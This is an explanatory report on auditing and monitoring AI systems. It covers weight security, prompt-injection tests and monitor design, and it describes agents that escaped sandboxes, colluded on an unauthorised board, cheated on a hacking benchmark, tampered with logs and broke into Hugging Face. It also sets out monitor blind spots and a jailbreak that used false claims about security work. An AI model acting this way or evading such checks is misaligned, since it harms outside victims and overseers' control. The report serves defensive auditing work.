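Safeguards are weakest on open-weight models. AISI reports that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals with basic techniques and turn off any filters that come with it. The developer can't ban a user who runs the model on a private computer, and can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

F5's rankings include one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 51.1% for capability, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8, but only 46.58 for security. Even a high security score would have meant little, because it would apply to the model as released and not to modified versions. Auditors should usually assume that an open-weight model's residual risk is close to its risk without safeguards.

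Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. AISI found early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. Further training may also restore what developers left out, as happened with the genome model Evo 2.

Strong safeguards on closed models can still delay misuse, because open models trail closed ones by several months. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but attackers can't yet use it easily. Software companies can use the closed model during those months to find and fix flaws in their products. The delay ends once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, so any audit of that model has to happen before then.

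## How is the security of the AI system itself audited?

The safeguards on a closed model are of little use once someone has stolen its weights, so auditors also check the security of the system's weights, training data, suppliers, tools and accounts. In 2026 they began to check the environments where developers train and test their models, because AI agents had broken out of some of them.

### Claims that an auditor can test

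Much of this auditing is ordinary computer security. Brown and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, advised the US government to treat AI systems as an extension of other software. They want developers to make claims precise enough that evidence could prove them false. The model for this is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a stated use. American regulators already require one from makers of infusion pumps. For software, assessors usually examine how well the company designed and built the product, then examine the product independently.

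A developer's claim that its model weights are secure is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker. RAND's five security levels, published in 2024, make such claims more precise. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal gangs and insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If a company claims level 3, its auditors know which attackers to imitate, and its customers know that the claim doesn't cover foreign intelligence services.

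NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Auditors can use it to look for kinds of attack that a company has overlooked. NIST has also been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Auditors can use the catalogue as a list of protections to look for, but they still have to test whether each one works.

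### Weights and training data

An auditor asks for a list of every copy of the model's weights, including backups and copies on partners' servers, and of every person and program that can read one. The auditor then compares the list with the access logs. Testers can also put a dummy file as large as the weights on the same server and try to copy it out undetected.

The large size of a model's weights helps the defender because they take time to copy. Suppose Larch, a fictional company that makes a coding assistant, has weights that fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the server can send out only 10 million bits a second, copying them takes just over nine days. At 10 billion bits a second, it takes about 13 minutes. The lower limit gives Larch's staff much more time to catch a thief, provided that the thief can't raise it with only a stolen administrator login.

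An attacker can also tamper with training data (known as poisoning), for instance by planting examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Auditors ask where each dataset came from and who could change it. They also ask for each file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A matching fingerprint shows that the data haven't changed since the developer took the first one, but it doesn't detect earlier poisoning. Testing the finished model may not reveal the poisoning either, because testers would have to guess the phrase.

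### Suppliers, tools and accounts

To check suppliers, auditors ask for an inventory of outside software and models, with the version and source of each, and compare it with lists of known flaws. Outside models also need to be monitored while they run, because an inventory doesn't show how a model behaves. For example, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports a claim by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

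An ordinary audit checks that each account has only the access its job requires. With an AI agent, auditors also have to consider how its permissions combine. An agent might have permission to read incoming email, open private files and send messages, each for a good reason. But a stranger could email the agent hidden instructions to find a password and send it back. To test for this, auditors plant harmless instructions in emails, web pages and documents, and count how often the agent follows them. They also check whether a person has to approve risky actions.

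This test should also include messages from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's system. A second agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

For staff accounts, auditors compare the list of logins with the list of current employees, try a former employee's login, and check that copying the weights requires a second person's approval. Agents need individual accounts as well. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same login for one internal service, and stopped giving it to new jobs after a security incident in early July. With separate logins, investigators can more easily tell which agent did what and cut off one agent without stopping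 the rest.

Auditors then check whether each reported weakness was fixed. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI, which led to changes in its products, policy enforcement and filter training. An auditor would want to see a retest for each reported vulnerability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A model can be dangerous before its developer decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

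OpenAI was testing the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for a way to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

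About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. This extra work was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

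OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning also used the board more.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The attack followed several weeks of warnings, which OpenAI's two accounts describe.

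| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the known weakness, then resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
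| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 |

The July 5 response fixed a weakness in the software but did not change the agents' tendency to look for such weaknesses, and within a few days they found another. An auditor reviewing such an incident should ask why the agents attacked the service, as well as whether the company fixed the weakness.

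Training may partly explain why the prototype probed systems it was not supposed to touch. OpenAI found that it had received rewards for doing so, and that the behaviour became more common over one training run. A company that tests for this behaviour only at the end of training may discover it after the agents have already had many chances to engage in it.

The independent investigation covered only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June and the following week, when the agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

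METR, which employs two of the three investigators, has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

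Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents during testing. AISI, a government tester, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8% of runs). If that rate held and the runs were independent, an ordinary ten-run test would have about a 57% chance of at least one run with an unsanctioned action. Testers should therefore routinely plan for such actions.

### Isolation and written scope

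A network diagram that shows no internet connection is poor evidence that an AI system is isolated. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that had one. Auditors should treat every service an agent can reach as part of the boundary, and have skilled attackers try to get out before the test begins.

OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it strengthened its defences before resuming training. But a more capable model may find routes that these red teams missed, so a developer needs to repeat the exercise for each new model.

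The test should also have a written scope that lists the systems an agent may touch and forbids the rest. Clear instructions help agents stay within it. OpenAI's preliminary experiments replaced the brief instructions it uses in research with the fuller instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. This could reduce the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its original level.

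Even with a detailed written scope, too many agents may overstep their limits. Suppose 600 of 1,200 agents would do so with brief instructions. If a detailed scope cut that number by 99 per cent, six would remain, and a single agent that gets out can share its method with the others. In July, some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A written scope therefore cannot replace isolation.

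The scope should also give agents an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that a task appears impossible. Testers need to keep some unsolved tasks, because a new model's first success on one may be the most important result of the test. But they can check that each task has a solution and avoid rewarding an agent that finds an answer by breaking the rules.

### Supervision and a way to stop the run

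During a dangerous test, someone has to be able to notice a problem and stop the run. OpenAI has expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and alert staff. It tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from July, when agents left their sandbox and later breached Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

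The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident closely and used what it learned to improve its monitoring. An auditor should also test the monitors on incidents that their designers haven't seen.

A second escape, on September 20, provided that kind of test. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it three minutes after that. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were unsure whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

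In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Each job sends an identifier with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if someone has withdrawn that permission. The model then stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects all requests, so an agent can't keep running by disabling Control Room.

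Those 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, about 2 hours and 42 minutes passed between the agent's request and the end of the run, nearly all of it after the alert. Control Room would have saved little time if staff had been just as unsure what to do. Auditors should therefore trigger a surprise alert during a harmless run and time the whole response.

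Auditors should also check what is still running after Control Room cuts off the model. The research job around the model may continue, and so might a program that an agent has already started. Stopping a run safely may also require cutting its network connection. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has used the system.

### Telling the people affected

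Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible. By then nine days had passed since the agents first got into its production systems. OpenAI also identified other organisations whose exposed logins the agents had used, and says it notified those affected.

Before a test begins, an auditor should ask who would contact an outside victim, how quickly, and what that person could tell the victim. The victim needs to know which of its systems the agents entered and what they took, and an altered log might not show either. Because the July agents tried to tamper with logs, the records should be stored where agents can never change them and can read them only if necessary.

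In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses what to report. Auditors could compare the published cases with the company's internal alerts to check whether it left out any serious cases.

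### What OpenAI changed

On November 18 OpenAI described how it now controls risk from training to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The models run in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, and a further barrier separates the whole group of computers from the internet. OpenAI monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that any research job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case.

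The changes have disrupted model development. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. Cutting off the internet also removes a resource that helps agents learn. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that OpenAI has built an offline substitute with its own search index and copies of web pages, and that Anthropic had taken the same step earlier in October.

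Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from OpenAI. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, which cover the models' alignment and training, and the systems that monitor them. None is described as a test of whether the models can escape containment. Having an outside team try to break the containment would fill the most obvious gap.

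OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls the company's safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An auditor should therefore read the evidence behind each approval, since a job's safety case could be approved even if its argument is weak.

### Are realistic tests worth the danger?

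OpenAI argues that it must test models without their usual safeguards to learn what they can do and which protections they need, because a cautious test could miss an ability that attackers later discover. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon, so defenders need to know about these abilities early.

The argument against such tests is that outsiders bear part of the risk without agreeing to it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it developed and tested its models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem, but that does not reduce the risk to other companies whose servers the agents might reach.

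The July incident is a weak argument for accepting that risk, because the most dangerous parts of the test added little to its value. ExploitGym didn't require live internet access, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores. AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy, its hardest office-network range, and still learned a great deal about the models' abilities.

Offline tests can't fully show how an agent would behave on the internet, which released models do use, because copied web pages won't respond as real people and security teams would. To study that behaviour, a developer can follow the usual practice for hired hackers and get written permission from the owner of each system the agent will attack. The developer can then limit the agent's connection to those systems and have the owners' security staff watch the test as it runs.

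## What should continuous monitoring check?

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors tested it. Larch's safeguard tests were out of date within a month, after an engineer loosened the filter on its coding assistant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Monitoring means measuring the system while people use it, so that somebody notices when the audit no longer applies.

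### Why audits expire

Engineers use the word "drift" for changes that make earlier test results less valid. A supplier may update the model, sometimes without telling its customers, and the software around the model usually changes more often. A product that the auditors tested with professional programmers may become popular with students, or staff who used to check every answer may stop. Attackers also learn from each other, so a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person a few minutes to copy.

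Monitoring would be useful even if nothing changed after testing, because people use a product far more often than testers can test it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 requests. A test of 300 requests has about a 0.3% chance of including one, while a product that handles a million requests a day would make about ten such mistakes daily.

Methods for monitoring deployed AI systems are still immature, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). This report for NIST draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society. Workshop participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but said it was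 often unclear what to measure and how to respond to an anomaly.

An operator should therefore choose a measure, an alarm level and a response for each check before the system goes live. The table covers six checks that matter for the risks in this report. Its alarm levels are invented, so an operator would have to set its own.

| What to check | Measure | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
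| Accuracy on real tasks | Running total of unusually large errors | Total above 4 | Look for the cause, hold more reserve, switch to the fallback if necessary |
| Change in inputs | Population stability index | Above 0.2 over a month | Retest the model on the conditions that have become more common |
| Version and configuration | Comparison with the audited version | Any unapproved difference | Restore the audited version or retest |
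| Safeguard performance | 200 planted harmful requests a week | Six or more get through | Repair and retest, and restrict the riskiest features meanwhile |
| Signs of misuse | Two separate checks on conversations | Both flag the same conversation | A person reviews it and can suspend the account |
| Agents outside their permissions | Record of every system an agent contacts | One completed forbidden action | Stop the agent, preserve the logs, find out why it happened |

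### Accuracy on real tasks

Tarn, the invented grid operator that buys demand forecasts from an AI supplier, can easily check their accuracy because its meters show how much electricity customers used by the next day. The forecasts are normally wrong by about 2%.

If Tarn's alarm went off only when one day's error passed 5%, it would miss a model that was slowly getting worse. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from factory quality control, adds up smaller excesses. Each day Tarn takes the error and subtracts the normal 2%, then subtracts an allowance of 0.5 so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. It adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero:

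new total = max(0, old total + error − 2 − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total passes 4.

| Day | Error (%) | Error − 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

No single error reaches 5%, but the alarm goes off on the fifth day. If demand that day is 10,000 MW, an error of 4.2% is 420 MW, a little over half of Tarn's 800 MW reserve. Tarn therefore has time to act before customers lose power.

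The allowance and the limit determine what the alarm can detect. A steady error of 2.4% would never trigger it, while a steady error of 3.5% would trigger it on the fifth day. Auditors can test these settings by running the alarm on several years of Tarn's records, then counting the false alarms and the days it took to detect each known failure.

They should also check which errors go into the total. Tarn needs to score the supplier's original forecast, because staff corrections could hide a failing model. It should keep a separate total for forecasts that are too low, since those can cause power cuts, while forecasts that are too high mostly waste money.

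Tarn's own actions can distort the measurement too. If a forecast warns of a shortage, Tarn may pay factories to use less power that day. Demand then comes in lower than predicted, and a good forecast looks wrong. Before calculating the error, Tarn should add back the power that the factories agreed not to use.

Most AI assistants have no routine measurement, like a meter reading, to check their output against. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers to compare with a system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. A company may have to pay experts to mark a sample instead. If a coding assistant normally gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an engineer marks 200 tasks each week, random variation alone would move the measured error rate by up to about four percentage points in either direction. One week's sample therefore couldn't reliably reveal a rise from 10% to 12%, and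 the company would need a larger sample or several weeks of results.

### Changes in the inputs

Tarn can sometimes get a warning before the errors grow, by checking whether the model is receiving conditions unlike those it learned from. The population stability index measures how far the mix of inputs has moved:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a category's share of the inputs in the old data, p is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums the results for all categories. For example, Tarn might sort winter days by temperature and compare this winter with the winters in the model's training data.

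| Type of day | Old share (q) | New share (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Cool | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

Under a common rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one, so Tarn's 0.24 is moderate. Tarn has good reason to use a stricter limit of 0.2, because the share of cold days has doubled and the auditors found that the model's forecasts were 12% too low in extreme cold. It also has good reason to watch the share of cold days separately, because swapping the old and new shares gives the same index, so the index alone can't show whether the weather has become more or less dangerous.

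The index also needs enough data. If the weather hadn't changed and each day's temperature were independent, a single week of data would still push the index above 0.2 roughly half the time. With 30 days, this would happen about 5% of the time. Cold days tend to cluster, so the real false-alarm rate would be higher. Tarn should also compare winter with earlier winters, because otherwise normal seasonal cooling will set off the alarm every autumn.

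The same index works for an AI assistant if the company can sort requests by subject. Suppose 1% of the requests to Larch's coding assistant concerned industrial controllers at the time of the audit, and 10% do now. The index is about 0.22. Larch's claim that its assistant poses little risk to water pumps would be worth rechecking, even if the model hadn't changed.

Forecasts can get worse even when the index is stable. If thousands of homes replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, each degree of cold will add more electricity demand than it used to, and the forecasts will be too low. The index may stay near zero because the temperatures still resemble those in the training data, so only the accuracy check would detect the error.

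The accuracy check can be too slow in other cases. On the first day of extreme cold, an error of 12% would add 9.5 to the running total and trigger the alarm at once, but Tarn would already be 400 MW short of power. A check on tomorrow's weather forecast could warn the control room a day earlier, in time to schedule another power station or use Tarn's fallback.

### Versions and safeguards

An operator can detect changes in the system itself by taking digital fingerprints of the model, its instructions, filters and tool permissions when the auditors test them. Software then checks every day whether the current fingerprints match. At Larch, this would have revealed the loosened filter within a day, and somebody would have had to restore the filter or arrange new tests.

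If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the customer may have no file to fingerprint. Tarn could instead send the model the same 50 sets of past data each morning. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, its 50 forecasts should match the previous day's, and any difference suggests that the supplier has changed something.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers have to compare success rates. If they ask the same 200 questions each time, a fall from 90% correct to 80% would stand out clearly from random variation, but a fall to 87% would not. To learn of small changes, testers therefore need to ask more questions or have the supplier promise to announce them.

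An inventory also covers only the systems that the organisation knows about. Participants in NIST's workshops described employees who had access to approved AI tools but still used personal accounts for some of their work. Rao and colleagues report that vendors release new features faster than some customers can work out how to monitor them.

A filter can become less effective after the audit even if its settings haven't changed, because attackers have found a way past it. To measure this, the developer can send 200 harmful test requests each week from accounts that look ordinary. The filters must not be able to recognise these accounts, but the staff who investigate misuse need a list of them so that they don't waste time on the company's own tests.

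Suppose 1% of such requests normally get through, or two a week on average. An alarm set at six a week will go off by chance about once a year. If the true rate rises to 4%, the alarm has about an 80% chance of going off in any given week. Setting it at three would catch the change sooner, but it would then go off by chance about one week in three.

The developer should add new attack methods to the test as they become public. Otherwise engineers will gradually adjust the filters to the attacks already in the test, and the score will stay high while real attackers use other methods. The developer should keep some of the old requests to tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker filter or a harder test. It should also keep measuring wrongful refusals, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

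### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Planted requests measure how well safeguards work against known attacks. To find real misuse, a developer has to search its users' conversations, nearly all of which are innocent.

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. (These numbers are invented.) The detector would flag nine or ten malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. It would label 99.9% of all conversations correctly, but only about one in 10,500 flagged conversations would be malicious.

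The developer could then run a second check on everything the first one flags. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious conversations and also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, independently of the first check.

| | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 99,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.5 on average | About 100,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | 8.55 on average | About 100 |

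About one in 13 of the conversations left after the second check is malicious. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours after the first check alone. On average, the second check misses about one malicious conversation that the first check flagged.

This result depends heavily on the two checks making independent mistakes. If both react to the names of viruses, they will flag many of the same virologists. If the second check wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent conversations that the first one flagged, instead of 0.1%, about 30,000 innocent conversations would remain, and reviewing them would take 5,000 hours.

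An auditor can test whether two checks make independent errors by running the second on 1,000 innocent conversations that the first flagged. If the second check normally flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it should flag about one of these. If it flags 300, the developer can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both checks flag an innocent conversation. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence. For example, one might use the text, and the other might use how fast the requests arrive and whether the account has used a stolen card.

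Auditors also need to know how much misuse both checks miss. They can test this by planting malicious conversations. If they plant 100 and the detector catches 95, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 89% to 98%. This estimate covers only the kinds of misuse that the auditors thought of. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations won't help much when misuse is this rare. Even a sample of a million would have only about a 1% chance of including any particular missed conversation.

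### Looking at accounts as well as conversations

Grouping conversations by account can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 200 each, and a person reviews any account with at least five flags from the first check. If false alarms were spread randomly across accounts, only about one innocent account would get five flags. An attacker who held all ten malicious conversations on one account would almost certainly get at least five, so the developer might not need the second check.

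However, some users are more likely than others to trigger false alarms. A security researcher may send suspicious-looking requests every day and reach five flags within a week. The attacker can also open ten accounts and hold one malicious conversation on each, so that no account is likely to reach the limit. The developer would then have to link the accounts through shared payment details, network addresses or patterns of behaviour.

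Linking accounts means collecting more information about all users, including innocent ones. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. They note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, the times and details in an incident report can reveal who the user was.

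The second independent check also helps with privacy, because it cuts the number of innocent people whose conversations staff would read from about 100,000 to about 100, assuming one conversation each. The developer can also let software do the early checks, show reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation, and delete most unflagged logs after a fixed period. If it deletes them too soon, it may lose evidence of the early stages of a slow attack. Auditors should therefore compare how long the developer keeps its logs with how long known cases took to develop.

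An outside auditor may not need to read the conversations. It could supply the planted test cases, receive the results, and check a record of which employees opened which conversations and why.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Monitoring has already caught at least one serious case of misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

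The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while the human operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

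Checking individual requests would have revealed little. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

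The case is good evidence for monitoring patterns of behaviour as well as single requests. It is weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm, because some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic detected the campaign. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. More patient attackers could have slowed their requests to a human pace, although they would have lost much of the speed that made AI useful.

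All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and the company could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they used another company's model for part of the work, that company would have held the rest of the evidence. Developers could find such campaigns sooner by sharing warning signs, such as attackers' network addresses.

Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports, and a public malware catalogue links the September 2026 edition to 37 separately labelled groups. A longer list of groups could mean that misuse is growing, that detection has improved, or both. To tell these apart, a developer would have to run the same planted tests each year and publish the share its monitors caught.

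### Agents outside their permissions

The espionage campaign was deliberate, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose Tarn lets an agent read the demand forecast and propose a schedule, but not send the schedule to power stations. Tarn should record every system the agent contacts, using network logs rather than the agent's description of what it did.

One completed forbidden action should stop the agent. Blocked attempts need a higher alarm threshold, because an agent may occasionally try a closed connection by mistake. If it normally makes two such attempts a week and makes 40 one night, staff should find out why before letting it continue.

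OpenAI has described its monitoring of agents in some detail since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack began during internal cyber tests, and OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during those tests. In November, it said it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployments.

Internal use is worth monitoring because employees may give a model wide access. The Chinese outlet IT之家, reporting on OpenAI's November statement, says staff can let models use the wider internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's monitoring of this use looks mainly for models that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

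OpenAI's monitoring system has four layers, which use little computing power at first and more on cases that look suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's account of OpenAI's October post.

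Because the classifiers may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This is sensible, but it works less well when misses are rare. The sample has an 87% chance of including at least one missed case if the classifiers miss 40, but only about a 10% chance if they miss two. This weakness doesn't affect OpenAI's frontier training runs or the internal traffic of its coding product, Codex, which skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

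The reviewer depends partly on what the agent writes down, so an agent that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI says it measures how easily monitors can detect such behaviour, both during training and before deployment. Rao and colleagues warn that a model may also behave differently when it detects monitoring. The comparison with network logs is valuable because the logs record a connection to a forbidden server whatever the agent wrote.

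The speed of an alert matters as much as its accuracy. In August, OpenAI said it had designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Auditors should measure the time from the activity itself, because timing from detection leaves out any delay in detecting it. For frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, OpenAI's reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI plans to move to checks at least every 30 minutes.

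Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on what the agent can reach. It would have been enough to interrupt even the quickest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network, which took more than five hours. But in Booz Allen's laboratory, a model was acting inside a factory's control zone after just over 16 minutes. An agent with access to industrial controllers therefore needs limits that block forbidden commands immediately, and monitoring to catch what they miss.

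Customers should also ask whether OpenAI's monitoring covers their own use. Diario TI's account of OpenAI's October post mentions only part of the external use of its models, while the November statement refers to most deployment settings. OpenAI's 35-second stop system covers research jobs, and Raj reports that the company has other systems for taking down models that serve the public. Taking down a model would also cut off every other customer using it, so an operator such as Tarn needs its own way to stop a single agent.

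### When a conclusion should lapse

Monitoring produces a stream of measurements, and auditors check whether those measurements are reliable and support a claim. There needs to be a rule that a bad measurement reopens the audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, including configurations and user behaviour. The frequency of checks should also depend on the risk, since a small change to a model with dangerous abilities may matter more than a large change to a harmless one.

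They also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. If one of those conditions fails, the conclusion would automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until somebody has reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have similar arrangements. For example, an aviation company has to seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements.

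At Larch, the loosened filter would have invalidated the conclusion that customers could get very little dangerous help from the product. The finding that the bare model could complete 30 of 50 break-in tasks would still have held, because the model hadn't changed. The auditors would only have needed to repeat the product tests, which is much cheaper than a new audit. A new model version would have invalidated both findings.

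It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are large enough to require a review. Financial auditors have established ways to judge whether an error is material, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to judge changes to AI systems. If every change requires a review, the auditors will be overwhelmed and the company may avoid making useful repairs. If only large changes do, a company can make many small ones without ever being reviewed.

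Monitoring should include comparing each new version with the one the auditors tested, rather than with the previous one, so that it catches small changes that together pass the limit. Larch could run the tests automatically on every update and call the auditors only when a result passes the limit.

Some triggers have to come from outside the company. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on Larch's assistant, the audit's conclusion about safeguards is wrong, even if Larch's fingerprints and settings all match. An incident at another company that uses the same model should also prompt a review. An expiry date provides some protection against changes nobody notices.

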